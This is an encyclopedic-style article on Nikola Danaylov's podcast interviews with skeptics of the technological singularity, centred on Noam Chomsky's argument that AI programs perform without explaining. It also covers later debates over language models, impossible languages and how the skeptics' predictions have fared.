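# Nikola Danaylov's interviews with Noam Chomsky and other skeptics of the technological singularity

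## The podcast and the claim its guests were asked about

Nikola Danaylov is a Bulgarian-born futurist in Toronto who has recorded more than 300 interviews about artificial intelligence (AI) and the technological singularity. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. His guests include the novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea. He has also interviewed established scientists and writers who told him they did not believe the prediction. The best known is the linguist Noam Chomsky, who dismissed the singularity as science fiction in October 2013.

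Danaylov came to the subject from outside computing. He served in Bulgaria's armed forces and later studied drone warfare in North America, which introduced him to the idea, according to the notes for *Nikola Danaylov on the Future Grind Podcast* (2018). His website, Singularity Weblog, lists a bachelor's degree in political science, philosophy and economics from the University of Toronto and a master's in political science from York University, with a thesis on security where human and machine intelligence meet. Danaylov recalled in *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (2016) that he had to get over a lack of domain knowledge before he could begin blogging and podcasting.

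Danaylov opened the blog on 21 October 2009 with a question, "Will technology replace biology?", and wrote under the name "Socrates". In that post, *Welcome to Singularity Blog* (2009), he promised opinions but did not claim they were superior, and he described the site as a stage for a "Singularity Symposium" where anyone could join the debate. The podcast followed in 2010, and he posted its fifth episode, with the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, on 26 September. The show was then called Singularity 1on1, and it still had that name when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016) published his appeal for funds. By May 2017 he was posting under the present name, Singularity.FM.

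In *Why I Call Myself Socrates*, Danaylov (2015) wrote that he had not deliberately chosen the pseudonym "Socrates". People had called him a contrarian, a misfit and a gadfly since childhood, and Socrates was the one person he knew of who fitted all the descriptions. He also admired Socrates for refusing to sell wisdom as the sophists did, and he linked this to his own refusal to fund the podcast through advertising or sponsorship. He has lived largely on listeners' donations instead. ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016) describes him as "a man with many questions and few answers of his own".

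### Several claims under one name

In April 2012 Danaylov published *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, which lists sixteen definitions and leaves the seventeenth place open for the reader's own. The list later helped explain why his guests so often talked past one another.

The oldest technical version of the claim comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who never used the word "singularity". Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and it remains the mechanism most often proposed for the singularity.

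Whether the process explodes depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last, which Good's argument leaves open. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and every later machine needs half as long as the one before. The design times are then 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total never exceeds four years, however many generations follow. Suppose instead that every generation takes two years, because the problems get harder as fast as the designers improve. Ability then grows like savings at compound interest, quickly but without a sudden break. If the problems get harder faster than the designers improve, progress slows.

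Vinge instead emphasized the limits of prediction. When he introduced the term in *Omni* magazine in 1983, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, after which "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". In a 1993 essay, he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and named four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

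In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period, rather than an event, in which technology advances so fast and with such far-reaching effects that people's lives are "irreversibly transformed". The definition does not mention self-improving machines, although they play a large part in the book.

Because of these differences, a skeptic's argument may count against one version of the singularity but not another. Showing that no computer can equal a brain would answer Good, but it wouldn't rule out Vinge's biological route. An argument that technical progress is slowing counts against Kurzweil but not necessarily against Good, who needs only one sufficiently capable machine. Danaylov's list includes a related point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made in 2007. Yudkowsky sorted the definitions into three schools (accelerating change, the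 event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and argued that many of them contradict each other. For instance, Kurzweil extends today's trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, where Vinge thought prediction must stop.

The term later took on another meaning. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood, a repeat guest on the show, equates the singularity with the expected creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Danaylov favours Vinge's version, including Good's mechanism, but concedes that people use the word "to show (or hide) our own ignorance".

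### Kurzweil's case

Danaylov posted his interview with Kurzweil in October 2012. He had wanted it since the first episode and did not pretend to be neutral about it. In Singularity Weblog's *Ray Kurzweil on How To Create A Mind* (2012), he wrote that without *The Singularity Is Near* he would be neither blogging nor podcasting. His episode notes usually consist of a list of topics and a favourite quotation. Those for Kurzweil mention the singularity "and some criticism thereof", the benefits of reverse-engineering the brain, and Kurzweil's Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind. The arguments behind these topics are in Kurzweil's books.

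Kurzweil began as an inventor of practical things, including a reading machine for the blind and software that recognizes printed text in any ordinary typeface. His interest in forecasting grew out of that work. He explains in *The Singularity* that most inventions fail because the surrounding conditions are not in place when the product is ready, so he started to build mathematical models of how technologies develop. He found that the number of calculations a dollar can buy has doubled steadily. In *The Singularity Is Near* he traces this pattern back through integrated circuits, transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to the electromechanical calculators of around 1900. When people object that chips cannot shrink for ever, he replies that each earlier technology also reached its limits and another took over.

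Fast hardware is useless without a design to run on it, and Kurzweil's theory of mind is meant to supply one. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argues that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of roughly 300 million copies of much the same module. Each module has about a hundred neurons and can recognize one pattern. The modules form a hierarchy. Some at the bottom respond to simple strokes, such as the crossbar of a capital A. Their outputs feed modules that respond to letters, which feed modules for words, and modules far higher up respond to things like irony. Signals also travel downwards. Once a reader has read A, P, P and L, the module for "apple" makes the module for E easier to trigger, so even a smudged E will be recognized.

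If Kurzweil is right about this, engineers need to understand one module and how the hierarchy learns, and then build enough modules, but they don't need to copy the brain connection by connection. As support, he points out that layered statistical models of this general kind had worked well in speech recognition, his own field. Their success is stronger evidence that such a hierarchy can recognize things than that recognition is all there is to thinking.

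Kurzweil bases his dates on these two strands. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses with it in writing cannot reliably tell it from a person. He expects the singularity in 2045. Years later, he kept to both dates in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*.

### Why steady doubling gives near dates

Kurzweil told the radio host Brooke Gladstone in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that the intelligence of the combined human and machine civilization will have grown "a billionfold" by 2045. An old story about rice shows why such growth need not take many centuries, as it might seem to. In *Why the Future adds 0*, Danaylov (2017) begins the introduction to his own book with the temple pudding that the story explains. A king loses a game of chess and must pay in rice: one grain for the first square of the board, two for the second, four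 for the third, and so on.

After ten doublings he owes 1,024 grains for a single square, after twenty about a million, and after thirty 1,073,741,824. A billionfold increase therefore takes only thirty doublings. Kurzweil puts the doubling time for computing power per dollar at about a year. The date of a billionfold increase, counted from the 2012 interview, depends on the doubling time as follows.

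| One doubling every | Growth from 2012 to 2045 | Billionfold growth by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.6 billion times | 2042 |
| 18 months | 4.2 million times | 2057 |
| 24 months | 93,000 times | 2072 |

Even the slowest of these rates reaches that point within a long human lifetime. The forecast would also change little if, as one might object, Kurzweil has underestimated the brain. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than he supposed, that adds ten doublings, or about ten years at his rate.

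The calculation depends on two assumptions that it cannot confirm. The first is that the doubling will continue. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose argument appeared on Danaylov's site in 2015, holds that technological progress follows an S-shaped logistic curve and will soon begin to slow. Kurzweil expects exponential growth, but the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly the same, so a good fit to past data cannot show which of them is right. The second assumption is that more calculation brings more intelligence. The table measures operations per dollar, and a billion times more operations make a machine a billion times smarter only if someone knows how to use them to produce intelligence.

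### Deep Blue and Watson

When Kurzweil and Chomsky appeared on the show, the public knew machine intelligence mainly through two IBM systems. One of them, Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second, looked many moves ahead, and scored the resulting positions by rules its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help.

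Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in its history. It had to handle puns and indirect clues in ordinary English. The program broke each clue into parts, searched a large store of text for possible answers, and ran many separate tests of how well the evidence supported each one. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was high enough. Danaylov interviewed David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, twice, and he also lists Watson among the topics he covered with Kurzweil.

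Both machines fitted Kurzweil's curve, in that faster computers and better programs were making it possible for machines to do tasks that once only gifted people could do. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and viewers learned little from Watson's victory about how Jennings or Rutter had found their answers.

### How Danaylov questions his guests

Danaylov prepares at length for his interviews. Before interviewing Ray Kurzweil, he read an early copy of Kurzweil's new book. In *My Interview With Ray Kurzweil, His New Book And Your Questions*, Danaylov (2012) invited readers to send in questions and wondered whether he could find any that Kurzweil had not already heard. He hoped the interview would last sixty minutes. By 2016 he was calling his long format "anti-TED-type", in contrast to the short, polished talks of the TED conferences, and he described his aim as a symposium in which people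 give birth to their own ideas. The historical Socrates used the same image when he compared himself to a midwife.

Danaylov raises some of the same subjects with different guests. The notes to *Marvin Minsky on AI* (2013), an interview with one of the founders of the field, cover much of the same ground as those for the Kurzweil interview nine months earlier. Danaylov discussed with both men how they got into the field, the Turing test and the singularity. He also discussed reverse-engineering the brain with Kurzweil, and the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate a brain, with Minsky. Minsky's answers differed from Kurzweil's. The episode's title has him calling the Turing test a joke, and he explained why he thought progress in AI had stalled.

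Kurzweil's claims became a regular topic for later guests. According to the episode summaries on Singularity Weblog, the psychologist Gary Marcus came on soon after Kurzweil and criticized his "Dubious New Theory of Mind", and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained why she finds Kurzweil's books "mostly ridiculous". Danaylov also argues for his own views. He called his second conversation with the economist Robin Hanson the show's most vigorous debate so far, and said he had never disagreed more with a guest.

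Danaylov's interviews are not a survey of expert opinion, because he picks his guests and many of them write about the future for a living. By 2015 he had interviewed 170 people. In *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (2015), the hosts report no consensus among them, only some clusters of opinion, a few of which match the guests' disciplines. They add that Danaylov was less convinced of the singularity than when he started.

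The skeptics objected to different parts of the forecast. Chomsky complained that AI, however well it performs, explains nothing about intelligence. Marcus and Mitchell doubted that the methods of their day would lead to general intelligence. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel went further and denied that any digital computer could reproduce a brain. Others thought the forecast was closer to faith than to science. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had taken that view early on, in the twenty-fourth episode, which Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast* lists as "The Singularity Is A Religion for Geeks".

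## Noam Chomsky on programs that perform but do not explain

Chomsky was 84 when Danaylov posted their interview on 5 October 2013. He had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1955. His early writing on language helped end the dominance of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through learned associations between actions and rewards. Chomsky held that children are born with a capacity for language, much as they are born with a visual system. He later came to think that AI researchers were repeating the behaviourists' mistake with faster machines.

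Danaylov (2013) wrote in *Noam Chomsky on AI* that the interview started late, felt rushed and ran short, and that he was nervous throughout and "messed up some of my questions and timing". In thirty minutes, he and Chomsky discussed Chomsky's work as both an academic and an activist, AI and reverse-engineering the brain, the slow progress of civilization, the singularity, and why Chomsky regards Deep Blue and Watson as "little more than PR".

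Chomsky's verdict on the singularity is the episode's title, "The Singularity is Science Fiction!". Three days later a notice on the blog 33rd Square, *Noam Chomsky Calls The Singularity Science Fiction* (2013), reported that he felt it was not going to happen and that he had also talked about the fate of the species. He was clearer about which dangers he ranks highest in a later conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Noam Chomsky on Language, Left Libertarianism, and Progress* (2023), where he named "two enormous crises", nuclear war and the destruction of the environment.

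### A program as a theory

In Danaylov's favourite quotation from the interview, Chomsky defines a program as a theory written in a complicated notation so that a machine can execute it. He argues that people should therefore judge a program as they judge any other theory, by whether it gives "insight and understanding". He thinks the AI programs under discussion give none. Making a smart machine would require designing a theory of being smart, and he says "we're eons away from doing that".

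Deep Blue's program, for example, read as a theory of how people play chess, would imply that a player finds a good move by searching 200 million positions a second for the best score. This is plainly false of Kasparov, since no person can examine more than a few positions in that time. Someone who understood every line of the code would know how to beat Kasparov but not how he picks the few moves worth thinking about.

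Chomsky made a similar complaint in Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*. The article gives neither the interviewer's name nor the date of the remarks, so it is evidence of his general view, not of what he told Danaylov. He said it had been obvious since 1950 that a program could beat a grandmaster if a hundred grandmasters spent years working out the possible circumstances in advance. He said the feat was good for IBM but had "no intellectual interest". His description fits Deep Blue's library of opening moves better than its search, which contributed more to its play. He said he would be impressed by a machine that could do anything like the creative things every four-year-old does.

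Deep Blue did show that a program can beat anyone at chess without being generally intelligent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed otherwise in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). But this is a discovery about chess and doesn't answer Chomsky's question about minds.

### The fuller version he gave Yarden Katz

A year earlier, in an interview for *The Atlantic* titled *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), Chomsky had explained at length what he means by understanding. Katz asked him why statistical methods had replaced the logic-based AI of earlier decades and whether this was a step in the right direction.

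Chomsky answered with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody wants to abolish the physics department and do physics "the right way". He films endless hours of what happens outside the window, feeds the tapes into the biggest computer available and runs a statistical analysis. The computer will predict what happens outside the window next much better than the physicists could, but nobody will have learned any physics. Physicists since Galileo have instead imagined a ball on a frictionless plane, which does not exist, found the principle that governs it, and added friction and wind later if they needed a closer fit. Chomsky said that work on language had likewise replaced the search for principles with statistical analysis. With enough data and better statistics, a program can approximate the whole archive of *The Wall Street Journal*, "but you learn nothing about the language".

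Chomsky did not object to statistics as such, and he also criticized older AI, which he thought had tried to gain understanding by "throwing a complicated machine" at systems that people barely understood. He worried that researchers who do not know what to look for can get good results and draw the wrong conclusion. His example was a seventeenth-century experiment in which someone dried and weighed a pile of earth, planted a willow branch in it and added measured amounts of water. The tree grew but the amount of earth stayed the same, so water seemed to have turned into wood. The measurements were sound, but nobody yet knew about photosynthesis or what plants take from the air.

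Chomsky was just as doubtful about copying the brain from its wiring. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and still cannot predict what the worm will do. He suggested that this may be "because you're looking in the wrong place".

An example from his own field shows what he does count as insight. In the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", English speakers attach "instinctively" to "swim", although "fly" is nearer and would make better sense. Finding the nearest verb would be the easier computation, but speakers look for the verb that ranks highest in the structure of the sentence, and Chomsky holds that no human language uses the easier rule. He also cited experiments in which people were taught invented languages with rules based on counting, such as negating a sentence by changing its third word. The learners could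 work out the rule, but apparently without activating the brain's usual language areas, as though they were solving a puzzle. He conceded that this needed more work. If it is right, though, it shows which languages people cannot acquire in the ordinary way, a fact about the mind that a good fit to newspaper text does not reveal.

### Building what nobody understands

So far, this argument does not rule out a singularity. To get from "we have no theory of being smart" to "no smart machines", Chomsky needs the further premise that people cannot build a thing before they have a theory of it. That is false as a general rule. Steam engines pumped out mines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. Farmers bred cattle without knowing genetics, and evolution produced human intelligence without a theory.

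Chomsky seems to accept some of this. In remarks that AlterNet (2016) reported, he said that whatever a trained radiologist sees in an X-ray could conceivably go into a program, and that this would be useful. He also called Google's translator "kind of useful" for getting the gist of a text, but denied that it gives any insight into the nature of translation. MIT had hired him in 1955 to work on machine translation, and he had thought the project "pie-in-the-sky" because nobody understood what translators do. People now use machine translation every day, although there is still no accepted theory of what translators do.

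A weaker and more plausible premise is that engineers can make some progress by trial and error but will stall well short of general intelligence unless science catches up. Chomsky's account of MIT in the Katz interview points in this direction. When he arrived in the 1950s, engineering students learned practical tricks. By the 1960s they were all learning the same basic physics and mathematics, because science had become useful to engineers and the tricks went out of date too fast. Replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Gary Marcus attributes a similar position to Chomsky. Marcus points out that Chomsky has spent his career studying how humans acquire language, not building machines, and says Chomsky would probably consider AI engineering premature because it lacks a source of insight that is "likely to be essential".

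"Likely to be essential" is a prediction about engineering, and Chomsky's case against Deep Blue gives it little support. He had shown that a machine can do a task superbly without explaining how people do it. If anything, this makes it harder to argue that machines will need such an explanation before they can do the next task.

The definition of a program as a theory also fits some systems much better than others. IBM's engineers wrote and tuned Deep Blue's rules, so one can at least ask what theory they had in mind. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its engineers write a fairly short learning procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers that no one chose and that researchers can so far interpret only in part. Language models now write software and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades,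 without anyone first supplying a theory of being smart.

Chomsky's argument therefore weakens some forecasts more than others. Kurzweil's forecast depends on understanding how the neocortex works, which will take a long time if Chomsky is right about the state of brain science. Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is good at designing machines. It could happen even if neither the machine nor its makers could explain that skill, though an explanation would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to control the result.

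### Replies on Watson and on statistics

Ferrucci, Watson's team leader, appeared on the podcast both before and after Chomsky. His first interview came eighteen months before Chomsky called Watson PR. The notes to it, in Danaylov's *David Ferrucci on Creating IBM's Watson* (2012), list among the topics why Watson is not just a "statistical database" but natural language processing and much more. When Ferrucci returned, he and Danaylov discussed Chomsky's and Minsky's skepticism of Watson, according to Danaylov's *Former IBM Watson Team Leader David Ferrucci on AI and Elemental Cognition* (2019), but the notes don't include Ferrucci's response.

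Ferrucci's later career suggests he took part of the criticism seriously. By 2019 he was running Elemental Cognition, a company that aims to build systems that reveal the "why" behind their answers, which is close to what Chomsky found missing. But he did not share Chomsky's pessimism, and said of AGI in the book *Architects of Intelligence*, as excerpted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 19. DAVID FERRUCCI*, that "we do know how to do it, we just need to prove that".

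Kurzweil defended Watson against similar criticism in *How to Create a Mind*, published a year before Chomsky spoke to Danaylov. Earlier critics had said that Watson only processes statistics and has no true understanding. Kurzweil replied that the "statistics" are connection strengths spread across a large system, and that one could dismiss the connections in a human brain in the same words. People also settle an ambiguous phrase by judging which reading is likelier. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses "statistical" as an insult, but it does not answer Chomsky's complaint, because Watson and the brain might both weigh likelihoods but do so in different ways.

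Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gave the most thorough reply, though he too was responding to earlier remarks. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, Chomsky had said that people who apply statistical models to language define success as approximating unanalysed data, a notion he called "novel in the history of science". Norvig quotes and disputes this remark in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is neither the goal nor the measure of science. But he argues that science and engineering develop together, and that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" of a good scientific model because it shows that something is working right. He thinks Chomsky puts too much weight on theory and too little on gathering facts.

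One of Norvig's examples dates from 1957, when Chomsky offered two strings of words, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse. Neither had ever occurred in English, so he reasoned that any statistical model would rate them as equally improbable, although speakers can tell at once that only the first is grammatical. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model that sorts words into classes on newspaper text. It rated the first string about 200,000 times more probable than the second, which showed that Chomsky's claim about statistical models was wrong. Results of this sort did not change Chomsky's mind. When Katz brought up the probability of sentences, he said, "you can get a number if you want, but it doesn't mean anything".

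Chomsky expects to find simple principles beneath the mess of actual speech, but Norvig thinks there may be none. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) quotes him as saying that "nature's black box cannot necessarily be described by a simple model". If he is right, a model with millions of adjusted numbers might be the best theory of language anyone will get. Some language researchers took his side. *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, shares his reaction "on the whole".

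Norvig's principle still needs some care, because how much a model's success proves depends on what it is a model of. Pereira's result is good evidence that word order leaves strong statistical traces in text, but Deep Blue's victory is no evidence that Kasparov chose his moves the way the computer did.

*Fair play for machines*, a blog post from December 2013, criticizes Chomsky on different grounds. It refers only to "this interview", but very probably means Danaylov's, because it appeared ten weeks after his episode and describes the same dismissals of Deep Blue, Watson and the singularity. By its account, Chomsky cited Alan Turing's 1950 remark that the question of whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and took Turing to mean that the whole subject was unimportant. The post objects that Turing cared a great deal about thinking machines. It argues that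 he dropped the question because prejudice and confusion surround the words, and proposed his test so that judges would give machines "fair play".

Turing's paper supports this, since in its next sentence he predicts that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A reader quoted in the post offers a better version of Chomsky's view, taken from his book *Powers and Prospects*. There Chomsky holds that whether machines think is a matter of decision, not fact, like whether aeroplanes really fly. On that reading, the remark is not an argument against the singularity, because a machine that could design its own successor would have the same effects whatever people decided to call it. The post's author agrees with Chomsky that the singularity is science fiction and that Deep Blue and Watson were mainly marketing, but rejects the claim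 that AI has taught us nothing about thinking.

### ChatGPT and impossible languages

Chomsky returned to the subject in March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay written with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They called the new chatbots "marvels of machine learning" but repeated Chomsky's complaint that such programs perform without explaining, this time using the example of a falling apple. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe what happens (it falls) or predict it (it will fall if I open my hand). An explanation also covers cases nobody has seen, because it holds that any such object would fall due to gravity. They denied that ChatGPT can explain in this sense. They were milder about machines surpassing human minds than Chomsky had been in 2013, writing, "That day may come,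 but its dawn is not yet breaking." Fortune (2023) interpreted the essay to mean that AI equal to human intelligence was still far away.

Chomsky had made a more testable claim to Cowen a few days earlier. Cowen mentioned the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who had suggested that language models succeed because they detect a real structure in language, which would support Chomsky's theory. Chomsky called this partly true but misleading. Language models, he said, "work just as well for impossible languages as for possible languages", meaning languages that break the principles all human languages obey. He compared them to a periodic table that would teach us nothing about chemistry because it listed all the elements and all the impossible ones without distinguishing between them.

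In their commentary *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) added the objection that these systems need far more text than any person ever encounters. Chomsky has not been able to comment on later developments. *My Favourite Photo of Noam Chomsky and Where He Stands* (2025) recounts that news reports in June 2024 said a stroke had taken away his speech.

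Researchers have since tested the claim about impossible languages directly. They take ordinary text, distort it by a rule that no human language uses, train one model on the original and another on the distorted version, and compare how well each learns to predict its own language. They usually measure this by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among 20 equally likely words.

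Julie Kallini and colleagues published *Mission: Impossible Language Models* in 2024, and later studies followed its design. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words. In others they used a counting rule, much like the one Chomsky had described to Katz, that put the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb. The models learned real English most readily, which contradicts Chomsky, but the difference was slight for the counting rule.

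Two studies from 2025 extended the test beyond English and reached different conclusions. *Anything Goes?*, by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, used 12 languages from 4 families. GPT-2 could mostly tell a real language from its own distorted versions, but some distorted languages were easier for it than some real ones. The researchers also varied the word order in phrases like "these three green boxes". Four words can be arranged in 24 orders, some of which linguists have never found as the normal order in any language. Perplexity did not separate the orders that exist from those that don't, but a test of how the models generalized to new phrases did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have some humanlike leanings, but weaker ones than people have.

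Imry Ziv and colleagues applied the same method to more languages and distortions in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible version equally easily, and no measure they tried separated the possible languages as a group from the impossible ones. This is close to what Chomsky had told Cowen.

His "just as well" is too strong for English, then, but may be nearly right for many other languages, at least for a model as small and old as GPT-2. A slight preference for real languages also falls far short of the difference he describes in children, who he thinks cannot acquire the impossible ones as languages at all. These experiments can show whether a language model is a good theory of how children learn to speak. They provide little evidence about what such a model may eventually be able to do, because a machine that learns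 language differently from humans can still write a working program.

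## Other scientists on the limits of present AI and of brain simulation

Chomsky mainly complained that AI programs explain nothing. Other guests predicted what computers would be unable to do, and those predictions are easier to check. Marcus and Mitchell doubted only the AI methods of the time, whereas Nicolelis and Cicurel ruled out any digital copy of a brain. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often confuse them. Engineers might reach AGI by a new method even if today's fail, and computers might outdo people at most intellectual work without resembling a brain.

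### Marcus on learning from data

Marcus, then a psychology professor at New York University, came on the show in December 2012, soon after *The New Yorker* published his attack on Kurzweil's theory of mind. Kurzweil describes the mind as one module repeated many times, but Marcus considers it a "kluge", an engineers' word for a clumsy fix that works, because evolution has to add new parts to old ones rather than start again from a clean design. His book *Kluge* (2008) uses memory as an example. A computer fetches each item exactly from a known address, whereas people find memories through cues, so someone looking for their car may walk to where it was parked yesterday. If the whole mind is like this, an engineer could understand Kurzweil's module perfectly and still know little about the rest of the mind.

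Danaylov recently looked back on the episode in a note that appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Gary Marcus on AI*. He credits Marcus with arguing, when "almost nobody was listening", that intelligence is more than pattern-matching and that scale alone will not produce real AI.

When Marcus returned in 2019, deep learning, in which many-layered networks adjust millions of connections to fit examples, had taken over the field. Danaylov (2019), in *Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI*, introduces him as a skeptic about current approaches to AGI but "an optimist that we will eventually figure it all out". They discussed, among other things, the program that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, and the difference between closed and open systems. Go is closed because its rules never change and a program can practise it any number of times, whereas most of life is open. In a 2018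 paper on the same family of programs, Marcus had also pointed out that even these did not learn everything from scratch, because their designers had built in a method for searching through possible moves.

Marcus makes a fuller case in *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They call deep learning greedy, because it needs huge numbers of examples; opaque, because nobody can easily see why it gives an answer; and brittle, because it fails when circumstances differ from those it trained on. One of their examples is a scene from a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, and Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has. Readers understand why he slapped his pocket and that he hadn't noticed the loss until then, although Wilder mentions neither. Marcus and Davis conclude that a machine needs some knowledge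 of time, space, causes and people's minds before it can learn the rest, and that engineers should combine learning with older, rule-based methods of reasoning.

### Mitchell on common sense and abstraction

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also thinks that machines lack common sense, but she emphasizes abstraction more. Her doctoral work with Hofstadter was on letter puzzles. In one, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *ppqqrr* in the same way. Most people answer *ppqqss*, treating each pair as a single letter without being told to. Mitchell thinks people make such abstractions constantly, for instance when they hear a friend's story and say that the same thing happened to them.

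A program can score well on a task without learning what it seems to have learned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells a story from Melanie Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) about a student who seemed to have trained a network to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. The network had actually learned to detect blurry backgrounds, which are common in photographs of wildlife.

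Danaylov spoke with Melanie Mitchell in September 2020. In *Melanie Mitchell on AI*, posted under the name Socrates (2020), he gives his favourite quotation from the conversation, her remark that intelligence is "not the sum of a bunch of narrow intelligences but something much bigger". They also discussed the "fallacy of first steps", the belief that any success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. In a 2021 paper, Mitchell illustrated this fallacy with a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

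This is also why she found Kurzweil's books "mostly ridiculous". She later explained that his arguments were all about hardware, and that neither software nor the scientific understanding of intelligence was improving at the same exponential rate. She had believed that machines would not reach general human intelligence within a century. At a meeting at Google in 2014, however, she heard researchers predict it within thirty years and heard Hofstadter say he was terrified. She wrote afterwards that the meeting made her wonder whether she was underestimating the AI of the time. She dislikes the label "AI skeptic" because she works in the field and objects only to the idea that human-level intelligence will come easily.

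### Minsky on the Turing test

Marvin Minsky had no doubt that machines could think. He told the television series NOVA in *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2010) that the founders of AI had wanted "to build something that could do everything we do". *The Turing Test Trail to Turmoil* (Culpepper, 2015) quotes him as telling Danaylov in 2013 that the Turing test is a joke because it counts a machine as intelligent if an observer would take its behaviour for a human's. Minsky added that Turing had never meant it as a way to decide whether a machine was "really intelligent". He also told Danaylov that research was slowing down because of a lack of jobs for bright young researchers, according to 33rd Square's *Marvin Minsky Calls the Turing Test a Joke* (2013).

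Events have since supported his view of the test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Few people concluded that this settled the question of machine intelligence. His explanation for the slowdown was out of date within a few years, when companies were competing for young AI researchers.

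### How the predictions have fared

Common sense was the first of these limits to be overcome, at least as researchers then measured it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full." A program must decide what "it" refers to, and the answer changes from the cup to the bottle if "full" becomes "empty". Grammar doesn't settle the question, so Levesque expected only programs with some knowledge of pouring to do well. Language models scored above 90 percent in 2019, the year *Rebooting AI* and Mitchell's book came out. Marcus and Davis later co-wrote a history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, but they did not accept that the models had acquired common sense.

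Marcus made his most specific predictions in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet and listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

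The prediction about proofs has fared worst. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's language model. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Marcus said "any proof", so he could still be right on a technicality if some proofs can't be converted.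 But he had expected machines to struggle to translate existing proofs, and Claude helped to find one that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. The result has the least bearing on his kitchen prediction, which requires a robot.

AI models have improved quickly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems when the test appeared in November 2024. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32 percent by the end of that year.

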